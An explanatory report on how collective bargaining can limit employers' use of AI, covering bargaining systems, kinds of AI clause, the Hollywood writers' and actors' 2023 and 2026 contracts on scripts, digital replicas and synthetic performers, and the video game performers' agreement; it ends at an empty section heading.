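# Can collective bargaining constrain how AI is deployed beyond a single industry?

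## What is collective bargaining, and what could it limit about AI?

In collective bargaining, a trade union negotiates with one or more employers on behalf of a group of their workers. If the two sides agree, they sign a collective agreement, a contract that sets pay, hours and other terms of work for the whole group. These talks have covered technology for decades. Scandinavian unions negotiated over computer systems in the 1970s, according to *Participatory AI* (2025), and unions in many countries now negotiate over artificial intelligence. The best-known results come from Hollywood, where in 2023 the writers' and actors' unions won terms that restrict how studios may use AI in scripts and in copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Whether unions could win similar limits in other industries depends partly on the rules of bargaining, which differ widely between countries.

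A collective agreement binds employers, so it can govern which AI tools they use, what data they collect on staff, whether software or a manager makes a decision, and who loses work or earns a fee when AI takes over a task. It does not directly bind the company that built the AI unless that company's workers have their own agreement.

### From negotiation to contract

In the United States, federal law requires an employer to bargain once its employees have chosen a union. Both sides must meet at reasonable times and negotiate in good faith over "mandatory subjects", such as wages, hours and safety practices, which the employer may not change without bargaining first. But neither side has to agree to anything, according to *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law. When talks reach a genuine deadlock, or impasse, the employer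 may impose its last offer. The union can dispute that the deadlock was genuine, and the Board may then send the employer back to bargaining.

A union that wants a limit on AI therefore has, at most, a right to negotiate about it. To get the limit, the union has to offer the employer something in exchange or make refusal expensive, traditionally by striking.

Once the contract is in place, neither side may depart from it without the other's consent, except in extraordinary circumstances. Most contracts run for a fixed term. As of 2018, unions and employers in the OECD's mostly rich member states typically renewed agreements every one to two years, or every three in Australia, Chile and Sweden (Cazes, Garnero and colleagues, *Collective bargaining systems and workers’ voice arrangements in OECD countries*).

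The terms of a collective agreement seldom end as soon as it expires. In the United States, almost all of them stay in force while the two sides bargain over a successor, but the NLRB's *Collective bargaining rights* lists some exceptions, including the promise not to strike and the arbitration clause. A limit on AI can therefore stay in force after the contract expires while arbitration, the usual way to enforce it, lapses. Some other countries keep an old agreement in force until a new one replaces it. This protects workers whose employer refuses to renegotiate, but it can also leave them with outdated terms. Cazes and colleagues cite an estimate that at least half of Portugal's valid agreements in 2013 were more than eight years old. An eight-year-old AI clause today would date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

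### What happens when an employer breaks the agreement

Suppose a company has promised to tell the union before it installs monitoring software, then installs some without doing so. In a unionised American workplace, the usual remedy starts with a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. Union officials and managers try to settle it in stages. If they fail, a neutral arbitrator hears the case and issues a binding decision, which a court can enforce if the losing side ignores it. Other countries rely more on courts from the start. Norway, for example, has a Labour Court that rules on what collective agreements mean and whether someone has breached them.

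Workers can also strike over a breach, but many agreements contain a peace clause, in which the union promises not to strike over matters the agreement already settles. These clauses generally hold in the Nordic countries. In Italy and Spain the right to strike belongs to each worker, so they may strike whatever their union has signed.

None of this guarantees that employers comply, even on pay. Cazes and colleagues report estimates for 2007–09 that 13% of workers in Italy earned less than the negotiated minimum, compared with 8% in Germany and around 2% in Denmark and Finland. Workers can check their pay on a payslip, but it is much harder for anyone outside the manager's office to know whether a manager relied on an algorithm's score, so breaches of AI clauses probably go unnoticed more often.

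### Why non-members get the same terms

Non-members usually get the same terms as union members, although in principle a contract binds only the parties to it, here the employer (or its association) and the members of the union. An American union bargains for everyone in a defined group of jobs, called the bargaining unit, even in the 27 states where no employee has to join the union or pay dues. Austria and France also require an employer with an agreement to apply it to every employee. German law does not, but most German employers do so voluntarily, as Fornasier explains in *Collective Bargaining in Germany and its Interaction with State Legislation*. One reason, Cazes and colleagues note, is that employers sometimes do not know who belongs to the union. Separate terms can also be impractical for AI, since a firm could hardly run a camera system that watches only non-members.

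The arrangement weakens the incentive to join, because people who pay no dues still get the benefits. It also explains why bargaining coverage, the share of employees with terms set by a collective agreement, is normally higher than union density, the share who are union members. In OECD countries, coverage averages about 34% and density about 15%, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*.

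### One employer, a whole sector, or every firm in it

How far a limit on AI reaches depends heavily on which employers bargain with the union. In single-employer bargaining, the main form in two-thirds of OECD countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, the union negotiates with one company or workplace. If nurses at one hospital in Ohio win a rule that software may not set staffing levels without a head nurse's approval, the hospital across the street can still let software decide. *A Worthy Import*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that American law has no formal mechanism for creating sector-wide agreements. Employers may still choose to negotiate as a group, as the Hollywood studios do.

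In sectoral bargaining, unions negotiate with an employers' association for an entire industry. For example, a European country's bank workers' union and bankers' association might agree that banks will give three months' notice of any AI tool that rates employees. The agreement would bind all the association's members, including small banks where nobody has ever met a union official, but not an online bank that never joined.

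Governments can close that gap through extension, which applies a sectoral agreement to every employer in the sector. If the labour minister extends the bank agreement, the online bank must give notice as well. Extension is close to automatic in France and rare in Germany. Sweden, Britain and the United States do not have it. Defenders say it stops firms from undercutting one another on working conditions. Critics worry that large firms will agree to terms that smaller rivals cannot afford. An AI clause that requires a costly outside audit of every tool could have that effect.

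Company agreements can also sometimes change what a sectoral rule requires. In Germany, Austria and Italy, a company agreement may normally only improve on the sectoral one, unless the sectoral agreement allows exceptions. In Scandinavia, negotiators decide how much to leave to each company. The same clause on AI could therefore be a fixed minimum in one country and a starting point for local talks in another.

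### Works councils

Many European workplaces also have a works council, which all employees elect, whether or not they belong to a union. Its powers come from statute, while a union gets its mandate from the people who choose to join it. The difference is clearest in Germany, where a union may call a strike for a better agreement but a works council may not.

The German council instead has a legal right to be involved, and the employer needs its agreement on some subjects. Under the Works Constitution Act, in the English version from the Federal Ministry of Justice, these include introducing devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, with an equal number of members named by each side and a neutral chair. The council's rights over AI more generally are weaker. The employer must inform it in good time of plans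 to use AI in working procedures and consult it about the effects on staff, but does not need its approval. A council that has to assess an AI system can call in an expert without first proving that it needs one.

Unions keep priority on pay and conditions. A works council may not make its own agreement on matters that union agreements settle or normally settle, unless the union agreement permits it. Fornasier writes that councils in many other countries have only the right to be informed and consulted. In the United States, unions are the only such bodies that represent workers.

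### Six kinds of AI clause

An AI clause is any term of a collective agreement that governs how the employer may introduce or use AI. Such a clause can be as weak as a duty to send a letter or as strong as an outright ban. The examples here are ordered from weak to strong, and their wording is invented.

| Kind of clause | Invented example | What it would stop | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
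| Notice | "The company will tell the union 60 days before it introduces an AI tool." | Bringing in a tool secretly or overnight | Any tool at all, after 60 days |
| Consultation | "Before it buys an AI tool, the company will hear the union's objections and answer them in writing." | Buying first and explaining afterwards | Overruling every objection |
| Consent and payment | "The company will copy an employee's voice only with written consent and for a fee per use." | Copying a voice without permission, or reusing it for nothing | Buying consent from anyone willing to sell |
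| Human decision | "A manager, and not software, will decide every dismissal." | Dismissing someone on an automated score alone | Showing the manager the score |
| Job guarantee | "The company will lay off no current employee because of AI during this agreement." | Replacing present staff with AI | Automating tasks and leaving vacancies empty |
| Prohibition | "The company will not use AI to infer employees' emotions." | Using AI for that purpose at all | Every use that the clause does not name |

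Real agreements contain versions of several of these. The Hollywood terms on copies of performers require consent and payment. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes American newsroom contracts that require journalists to oversee AI-assisted output, and an older Belgian agreement that requires written information and consultation when new technology has significant effects on jobs or working conditions.

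The ranking is rough. A human-decision clause does little if the manager approves whatever the software recommends, and a job guarantee may not restrict the technology itself. Consent can be meaningless if a person who refuses does not get hired. Notice ranks last but can matter more than its position suggests, because a union that learns of a tool two months ahead has time to organise against it.

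Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) provides a little evidence on this last point. It reports a survey of 1,634 American union members that the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez conducted in early 2025. The most common protection against automated monitoring and management was a requirement that employers give notice, which 23% of members reported. Members who reported a notice clause were more likely to feel they had a say over technology at work, but those who reported limits on the data employers may collect were not. These are correlations between members' own reports, and 42% did not know whether their contract had any of these protections, so the survey cannot establish which clauses change what employers do.

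### How a limit could leave its industry

Extension applies a rule to every employer in a sector, but not to employers outside it. A limit can reach other sectors only if unions there copy it, a single agreement covers several sectors, or a legislature turns it into law. Negotiators already work at many levels. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a paper for the International Labour Organization by Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, examines talks at national, regional, sectoral, company and workplace levels across several continents.

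The simplest way for limits on AI to spread beyond one industry is for unions to copy each other's clauses, which needs no change in the law. Negotiators can look up what other unions have won in *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), which reviewed over 500 American agreements and catalogued technology provisions from more than 175 of them. Unions already do something similar with wages through pattern bargaining, in which one sector settles first and others follow. Manufacturing usually leads in Germany, Austria and the Nordic countries, and Japanese unions coordinate their company-level wage claims each spring. An AI clause is harder to copy than a percentage pay rise because it is often specific to the job. A warehouse union can't use a rule about screenwriting credits. It can borrow the principle behind the rule, perhaps consent or advance notice, but it still has to win that from its own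 employer.

An agreement across several sectors avoids that repetition. In Belgium and Norway, national union and employer bodies bargain centrally as well as by sector and company, so one agreement can cover both a bank and a brewery. Its terms are likely to be general, since they have to make sense in both.

A statute reaches furthest because it can bind employers whose staff have no union. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes Spain's Riders Law of 2021 as requiring that worker representatives receive information about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. The law spares unions from bargaining for the same duty one company at a time, but legislators control its wording, and a later parliament can repeal it without the unions' agreement.

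## What do the Hollywood agreements of 2023 and 2026 require?

Two union contracts limit how Hollywood studios use AI. One covers screenwriters, represented by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), and the other covers actors and other performers, represented by SAG-AFTRA. Both unions bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the major studios and streaming services. Both went on strike in 2023, won detailed terms on generative AI, and renewed them in 2026 for four years. Most of these terms set conditions on using AI, usually consent or payment, and neither contract stops a studio from generating a script or a performer.

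### Scripts written by AI

Article 72 of the writers' contract contains their AI terms, and *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints it in full. The article covers generative AI such as ChatGPT, which learns patterns from data and uses them to produce content. It excludes both older technology, such as visual effects, and software that performs "operational and analytical functions". It therefore probably doesn't cover a tool that predicts a script's box office earnings.

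Under Clause B, AI cannot be a "writer" because it is not a person, and the text it produces cannot be "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts that writers get paid for. The rule protects writers' fees. A studio pays less for a rewrite than for a new screenplay, so without the rule it could generate a bad first draft in a few minutes and hire someone to fix it at the lower rate.

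Clause C prevents this. If a studio gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells her to base a script on it, the studio must disclose that AI produced the text and calculate her fee as if it had given her nothing to work from. The text does not count in deciding the writing credit. It also cannot disqualify her from "separated rights", a package that the writer of an original story keeps and that includes payments for sequels.

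The contract includes two worked examples. In the first, a studio hires a writer to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay. It owes her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement that writers receive when they start with no assigned material. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise her version, he gets the ordinary rewrite minimum, because he is revising a human's script. In the second example, the studio supplies only an AI-generated story, and the writer turns it into a television script. The studio pays her for both the story and the script.

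A studio might try to avoid this by publishing the AI text first, since clause C covers only material that nobody has published or exploited. The companies agreed not to evade the clause by publishing AI text, but a union that suspected them of doing so would have to show that evasion was their purpose.

Writers may use AI themselves, but only with the studio's consent and under its policies. The studio can refuse, for example because AI text might weaken its copyright in the film. If it agrees, the finished work counts as literary material like any other script. Clause E bars a studio from requiring, as a condition of employment, that a writer use a program that generates script text, although the studio can require the use of software that checks for plagiarism. This is one of the few real prohibitions in either contract, but it is narrow because it doesn't cover writers who volunteer to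 use AI because they expect to get more work.

None of this requires a studio to hire a writer. In its summary of the deal, the WGA told members that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", which is true by definition, because clause B excludes AI text from "literary material". A studio that filmed an AI script without hiring anyone would not obviously breach Article 72.

The 2023 contract also limits how far studios can shrink a television writing staff. A series of 13 or more episodes must employ at least six writers once it is approved for production (Carpenter, 2023, *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract*). The rule does not mention AI, yet it may protect jobs more directly than anything in Article 72.

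### Training on scripts

The WGA had also sought a ban on using scripts written under the contract to train AI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2023), but it did not get one. Clause F leaves each side's legal rights as they were, and it preserves the argument that training on scripts infringes rights that some writers have kept. Some early commentary missed the lack of a ban. Carpenter quoted Susan Schurman, a labour relations professor at Rutgers University, as saying that the contract prevents the use of writers to train AI.

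The union has since pursued the issue outside its contracts. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page for members, lists a December 2024 letter calling on seven studio chief executives to stop the "theft" of writers' work for AI. It also lists two October 2026 briefs supporting the plaintiffs in the *New York Times* case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

The 2026 contract keeps every AI protection from 2023 and adds rules for licensing scripts to train AI. Under the memorandum of agreement that the WGA (2026) signed in April, a studio that sells such a licence must notify the union in writing. If the union asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, including payment to writers, "if any".

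The duty applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and wants to train a commercial system that the public can use. A studio owes no notice under the clause if it trains its own model on its script library, licenses the scripts to a sister company, or gives them to a developer for free. The clause also does not apply when a developer copies scripts without asking. Its scope might be disputed, because the WGA's summary for members (2026) describes it as covering films and episodes made from the scripts, while the contract mentions only "literary material".

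In 2023 the studios also agreed to meet regularly with SAG-AFTRA to discuss payment, again "if any", for recordings used to train systems that generate artificial performers. In 2026 the union won almost the same notice clause as the writers, covering recorded performances.

These clauses are near the bottom of the scale from notice to prohibition. Neither union can block a licence or claim a set share of the fee, but both learn that a deal exists, which they would need to know before asking for a share.

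### Digital replicas of actors

The actors' terms are longer, partly because there are several ways to copy a person. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) covers digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness. It distinguishes them by how the studio obtained them.

A studio makes an "employment-based" replica with the participation of an actor it has hired, typically by scanning her body, and then uses it in scenes she never performed. It makes an "independently created" replica without hiring the actor. For example, it might build a recognisable copy of a famous actor from old footage and cast it as a detective in a film he has nothing to do with.

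A studio must give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning her, or tell her when it hires her if the scan is less than 48 hours away. It needs her consent both to the scan and to the use of the replica in new material. She must sign or initial each consent separately, so that the studio cannot hide it in the small print, and the consent to use must contain a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". "For any purpose" would presumably be too vague and "falls from the bridge in scene 40" specific enough, but it is unclear how much detail is required between the two.

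A performer's consent remains valid after her death unless she limited it. If she never gave it, the studio has to ask whoever represents her rights, or the union if it cannot find that person.

The studio can ask for both consents in the contract she signs at the start, and these terms don't stop it from hiring someone else if she refuses. But to reuse the replica in a different production, it must get new written consent and negotiate a separate fee of at least the minimum day rate. It can get that consent when it first hires her only for projects it has already identified, such as the films of a trilogy. In answers to members' questions, SAG-AFTRA applied the same reasoning to television, saying that a studio that wants consent for a whole series must identify each episode and describe what the replica will do in it.

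The consent requirement has exceptions. A studio needs no consent if the scene remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", or for routine editing such as fixing continuity or a costume. It can also rewrite dialogue about a plane crash for an airline's version of the film without consent. For independently created replicas, it also needs no consent if the First Amendment protects the use, which may be the case for satire or a docudrama.

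#### What a replica costs

The fee depends on how long the actor would have worked. The studio estimates how many production days she would have needed to perform the replica's scenes in person, and pays her daily rate, or the minimum if that is higher, for each day:

replica fee = estimated days × daily rate

Suppose a studio hires an actor for one day at $1,500, an invented figure, and uses her replica in scenes that would have taken her an estimated four more days. It owes her $1,500 for the day she worked and $6,000 for the replica, the same basic pay as for five days in person. The studio can still save money because it doesn't need a crew and a set for those four days, and because the estimate leaves out overtime and rest periods. The actor also receives residuals, the payments performers get when a film or episode is shown again, for the replica's scenes if her own performance would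 have earned them.

The studio makes the estimate. It must act in good faith and use objective criteria, but an actor who thinks her scenes would have taken six days has to challenge the studio's figure.

Studios don't always have to pay extra to use a replica. If an actor's fee already covers more days than she has worked, the studio can use her replica for the remaining days at no extra charge. It also owes nothing for digitally moving her from the front seat of a car to the back in a scene she performed. Actors on Schedule F, the flat-fee contract for better-paid performers, receive no replica fee either. The formula therefore matters most to actors who work by the day, who are also in the weakest position to refuse a scan.

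### Background actors

Background actors had particular reason to worry about digital replicas. Audiences seldom recognise these actors, so a studio could reuse their faces with little risk of anyone noticing. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios had wanted to scan them, pay them for half a day and then use the replicas for any purpose.

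Under the 2023 terms, a background actor who comes in only to be scanned gets a full day's pay, and scanning on a working day counts as work time. The studio needs the actor's consent to create a digital replica and to use it in new footage. It may not obtain consent for other films when it hires the actor, and it must negotiate each reuse separately and pay at least the daily minimum. If the studio uses the replica in a principal role, it owes a principal performer's minimum for the estimated number of days. The contract sets no fee for using the replica only in the background of the same film.

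Studios also have to hire a minimum number of background actors on each production each day before they can use replicas instead. That minimum is the number of background actors the contract covers. In one of its two sets of background rules, the 2023 deal raised the number from 22 to 25 in television and from 57 to 85 in feature films.

For a stadium scene with 5,000 spectators, a film under those rules needs 85 background actors. It may fill the remaining seats with replicas of people who have consented, or by "tiling", which means filming one group and copying it across the stands. The contract exempts tiling from the replica rules. It also forbids a studio to use someone's replica to avoid hiring that person.

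### The renewals of 2026

The writers settled first. The WGA (2026) announced on 24 April that members had ratified the new contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (90.38%). It runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030.

SAG-AFTRA reached its deal on 2 May and opened voting on 14 May. Members approved it with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so only about 18% of eligible members voted for it. The agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Low turnout may indicate satisfaction or indifference, so the vote is weak evidence of what most members think of the AI terms.

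The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several changes to the actors' contract that repair gaps in the 2023 version. The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the performer's "physical participation", but studios can now make a replica from the footage they shoot for the film, without scanning the performer. The new contract gives these "no scan" replicas the same protection.

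The meaning of "scripted" has also changed. A studio needs no consent for changes that leave a scene substantially as scripted, so it could have rewritten the script after the actor performed the scene and then claimed that the altered scene matched it. Now the script must be one that the actor received by the last day she performed the scene.

The union reversed a concession on dubbing. The 2023 contract let studios use a replica to translate an actor's performance into another language without consent. SAG-AFTRA told members at the time that its existing contracts already permitted dubbing. From 1 July 2027, new productions will need the actor's consent to use a replica this way. The union also won a first minimum fee for independently created replicas, and residuals for some of them.

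A few of the new terms are outright bans. Studios may not use a child's replica to depict nudity or simulated sex. During a strike, they may not use a replica for work that requires consent and that the actor could refuse to do. Without this rule, a studio could keep some productions going with replicas of striking actors. Studios also may not use fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except to operate security equipment.

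Other additions are weaker. A studio now needs an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, but it does not automatically have to tell the actor the reason. A studio that sells a replica stays responsible for later misuse unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer promises to follow the contract's rules.

### Synthetic performers and Tilly Norwood

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated figure that looks like a real actor but, unlike a replica, does not copy any identifiable person, so no individual can refuse consent or ask for payment.

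The 2023 contract required a studio to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any" if it wanted to use a synthetic performer in a human part that a union actor would otherwise have played. Non-human characters were exempt because studios had long created them digitally. The contract also covered imitation by prompt. If a studio named a real actor in a prompt and produced a character with, for example, her recognisable eyes, it needed her consent and had to negotiate with her, but it had no further obligation to the union.

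Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", attracted heavy publicity in 2025 and made synthetic performers a contentious subject in Hollywood. Ahead of the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would have required a production that used a synthetic performer to pay the union roughly what a human in the part would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the AMPTP would not consider the tax, because studios had yet to use synthetic performers and did not want rules for a hypothetical case.

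The two sides agreed on a test instead. The studios promised to strongly favour human performers and said they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They have to justify using a synthetic performer rather than a digital replica, as well as rather than a person on set. If a scene is too dangerous for a stunt performer, that might explain why the studio needs a computer-generated figure, but not why it can't use a replica of an actor who gets paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that he thinks the comparison with replicas significantly narrows the use of synthetic performers, since he sees very little difference between what the two can do.

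If the studio and the union cannot agree, SAG-AFTRA can go to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what a human would have earned in the role. The studio could therefore pay more than it would under the proposed tax, but the amount is harder to predict.

TheWrap reports that the contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty also helps the union, because a studio that guesses wrong has to pay. He expects negotiation and possible arbitration to take about a month, which a production would have to build into its schedule. That could deter a small film with a fixed starting date, but a large studio can begin the process a month earlier.

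The published terms do not settle whether lower costs count as "value to the motion picture", so much will depend on how the first arbitrator interprets the phrase. A producer might argue that a synthetic performer saves $2 million, which pays for a better battle scene. If an arbitrator accepted lower costs as value, almost any synthetic performer would meet the requirement, because saving money is the main reason to use one. The comparison with replicas would not necessarily prevent this, since a synthetic performer would usually be cheaper than a replica too. SAG-AFTRA would presumably reply that the value has to appear on the screen.

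### One film under both contracts

A hypothetical studio starts shooting a thriller in the autumn of 2027, when all the 2026 terms apply. It has an AI system draft the screenplay, hires an actor for one day and uses her replica for the rest of her part, and casts a synthetic performer as a barman. The last column of the table uses the categories of AI clause from the previous section.

| What the studio does | Allowed, priced or barred | Kind of clause |
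|---|---|---|
| Generates a first draft with AI | Allowed | None |
| Asks a writer to rewrite the draft | Priced: it must disclose the draft's origin and pay and credit her as the first writer | Notice and payment |
| Tells her she must use a chatbot to write her version | Barred | Prohibition |
| Scans an actor hired for one day | Allowed with notice, a business reason and her signed consent | Consent and payment |
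| Uses her replica for another four days' worth of scenes | Priced at four days' pay, plus any residuals | Consent and payment |
| Dubs her performance into French with the replica | Allowed with her consent | Consent |
| Puts the replica in an unplanned sequel | Barred without new consent and a separate fee | Consent and payment |
| Uses the replica to keep filming while she is on strike | Barred if the use needs consent and she could refuse the work | Prohibition |
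| Fills a stadium with replicas | Allowed with consent, after hiring up to 85 real background actors | Closest to a job guarantee |
| Casts a synthetic performer as the barman | Allowed if it adds "significant additional value", after notice and bargaining | Notice and consultation, backed by damages |
| Casts a synthetic talking fox | Allowed | None |
| Sells an AI company a licence to train on the script | Allowed, with written notice and a meeting if the union asks | Notice and consultation |

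The synthetic barman is the hardest case. The studio might find that hiring a real actor for two days costs less than a month of negotiation and the risk of damages. It could also hire an actor and use his replica with his consent, for which the contract sets a clear price. The 2026 terms therefore seem to make synthetic performers unattractive for small parts, provided that SAG-AFTRA finds out about them and is willing to dispute their use in such parts.

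The studio could avoid the agreement's limits more easily with the script. Having to pay a writer in full for revising an AI draft removes most of the financial reason to start with one, but the studio could film the draft without hiring a writer. For a feature film, Article 72 would neither forbid this nor require a payment for it. The studio would still face other risks, such as a weak copyright claim or a bad film.

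### Criticism and enforcement

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the left. In November 2023 the World Socialist Web Site (2023) urged actors to reject their deal, arguing that it opened the door to replacing many of them with digital replicas and objecting that voting had begun before members could read the full agreement. The contract does allow replicas to do work that actors would otherwise have done in person. But the studio has to pay the actor for the days it saves, so an actor whose scenes go to her own replica keeps most of her basic pay. The contract doesn't compensate the make-up artist who would have worked on those days.

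*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from the labour-relations consultancy LRI Online, argued that Article 72 protects studios as much as writers, and that its benefits to writers were not necessarily a union victory. The argument has some merit, because a writer needs the studio's permission to use AI, but the studio can generate a draft without anyone's permission. The training question also remained open for both sides. But clause C does change what a studio owes, and the companies seem unlikely to have volunteered to pay a full screenplay fee for work on a script they already had.

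Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Under the 2023 actors' terms, an arbitrator can award only money for a breach of the AI sections, so they cannot order a studio to remove a replica from a film even if the actor never agreed to it. A wealthy studio could treat damages as a production cost, although that is now riskier because awards involving synthetic performers could be larger.

The unions also have to discover breaches. A writer who receives an outline may not be able to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Both unions can ask each studio to meet twice a year to discuss its use of generative AI, but the companies can insist on confidentiality. The WGA asks members to report any AI they encounter at work. It also tells them to refuse AI transcription when they pitch ideas over Zoom, arguing that a transcript amounts to written material the studio has not paid for.

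There is little public evidence of how the terms work in a dispute. The same WGA page, updated on 13 November 2026, describes court briefs, letters and support for legislation, but no grievance or arbitration under Article 72. It mainly covers policy work, so writers may have brought claims that it does not mention.

Media City Groove (2026), citing the newsletter *The Dailies*, reported that some actors also objected to committing to a four-year contract while AI was changing so quickly. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a partner at the law firm Loeb & Loeb, took a more favourable view in TheWrap. She thought case-by-case talks over synthetic performers would let the two sides adapt as the technology developed and give them firmer terms to write into the next contract. The writers have no comparable process. If studios start filming AI scripts without hiring a writer, the WGA can ask for a meeting, but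 it cannot add a ban before 2030 unless the studios agree.

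## Why could Hollywood unions win these limits, and have related unions repeated them?

The studios agreed to the 2023 terms only after strikes. About 11,500 writers stopped work on 2 May and stayed out for 148 days, and the actors joined them in July. SAG-AFTRA has since negotiated AI terms for video games and commercials, which makes it easier to tell which of Hollywood's advantages mattered.

### What gave the 2023 strikes their force

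AI was not the writers' main grievance at first. Fortune (2023) described it as a seemingly lesser demand that became existential during the walkout. Streaming had already damaged writers' careers, according to the Brookings case study *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024). A network comedy such as *Seinfeld* made 22 episodes a season and could employ its writers for 40 weeks, while a popular streaming series might make eight episodes. Half of television writers were earning the contract minimum, up from a third a decade earlier. Writers therefore had other strong reasons to begin the strike that produced the AI clauses.

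The unions also bargained with the whole industry at once. The AMPTP represents more than 350 producers, so a strike stopped work at all the major studios, and a studio that accepted limits on AI knew that its main rivals would have the same limits. Leaving the joint negotiations would not have helped a studio much, because nearly all established American screenwriters and screen actors belong to the unions. SAG-AFTRA's membership rules also bar a member from letting a producer use her digital replica in a production that should be under a union contract but isn't, according to the union's commercials agreement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

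The writers and actors were also on strike at the same time. A studio with finished scripts can keep filming without writers for a while, but not without actors. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models mathematically why unity might help in conflicts over AI. In the model, two sides fight a series of battles, and a side that splits into parts has only one part's strength in each battle. If employers form a single bloc twice as strong as the workers, the workers have a 33% chance of winning when they fight together and 24% when they split in two.

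The same formula gives united workers an 80% chance if those employers split into ten. On this model, the studios' joint bargaining hurt the unions because it stopped them from taking on one company at a time. Joint bargaining probably both makes a strike harder to win and extends the settlement to far more people. The percentages are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how strong a studio is relative to a union.

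Studios also had few substitutes for the strikers. Audiences pay to see particular actors, and although AI could produce a complete script in 2023, Brookings called the quality rudimentary. That made the writers hard to replace. It also made their AI demands easy to grant, because the studios did not yet rely on AI, but this advantage shrinks as the technology improves.

The law also helped the unions. An actor can often sue a company that exploits her recognisable face or voice without permission, so a studio that promises to ask first gives up less than it seems. Writers have no such right over their style, but AI-written text could weaken the copyright studios want in their films, which gives studios a reason to accept limits on it.

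Public support is harder to credit with winning the limits. WGA leaders presented the dispute as man against machine, in the tradition of *The Terminator*, according to Goethe-Institut's *Writers Take on AI in Hollywood Pen vs. Code*. Literary Hub's *What the WGA's Historic Contract Means for All Writers* describes support from workers well beyond Hollywood. Neither account shows that the studios conceded anything because of this support, though it may have kept up morale on the picket lines.

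The writers' 2026 talks are a rough test of these explanations. The union still bargained at the joint table, but nobody went on strike, and the main new AI term was notice of training licences. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* (2026) reports that only about half as many members voted as in 2023, and that the industry had contracted. This suggests that the strike mattered as much as the structure of bargaining. However, the writers had already won their basic AI terms and had a health fund to rescue, so they may have used their bargaining power on the fund instead.

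### Video games

Video game performers struck in July 2024, 20 months after their old contract had been due to expire. Their strike lasted more than twice as long as the writers' strike, at 320 days according to the International Screenwriters' Association's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*. This time AI was "the centerpiece of our proposal package", the voice actor and negotiator Sarah Elmaleh told Reuters in an interview carried by TRT World.

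Video game performers also bargained with a group of companies together. Comics Beat's *Video game industry actors pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* lists nine, including Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney's character-voice business. But the performers struck alone, and they could still work on some games that the strike did not cover.

Video game performers were also less recognisable than film actors. In a chart published in March, four months before members ratified the deal, SAG-AFTRA (2025) acknowledged that "we mostly perform characters that are not identifiable as us." The chart sets out each side's proposed wording, so readers can see who gave way. The last column of the table below draws on two law firms' summaries, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* and Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), and on the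 language-industry news site Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025).

| Issue | Union's proposal | Companies' proposal | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which replicas count | Also those that company records trace to a performer | Only those "objectively identifiable" as the performer | "Objectively identifiable" |
| Visual replicas | All new material | Scripted cinematic scenes | Scripted cinematic scenes |
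| AI prompted with a performer's name | Consent, usually at the replica rate | Consent for voices, with no minimum fee | Consent, with no minimum fee unless the game generates speech during play |
| Material for testing a game before production | Consent and a fee | No consent if the performer has worked on that series | No consent if the performer has worked on that series |
| Strikes | Consent to new material lapses | Consent continues for replicas already built into a game to generate dialogue | Consent continues for replicas already built in to generate speech |
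| Reporting | A report on how the company used each replica | "Reasonable efforts" to answer requests | A report within 90 days of release |

The companies prevailed on most of these points. The union did win the reports, which should make breaches easier to spot, and a fee for every 300 lines (about 3,000 words) spoken by a vocal replica.

The union asked only for a list of AI characters with no link to a real performer, and did not try to stop companies from inventing them. A game developer thus seems free to generate an anonymous guard's voice, whereas a film studio now has to justify using a synthetic performer in a human role.

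Smaller developers were more willing to settle. By April 2025, SAG-AFTRA (2025) had signed more than 195 games to either an interim agreement, which included AI terms, or a contract for independent productions. Some employers evidently found AI limits acceptable, although a small studio that needs a few hours of recording gives up less by agreeing to them than Activision would.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

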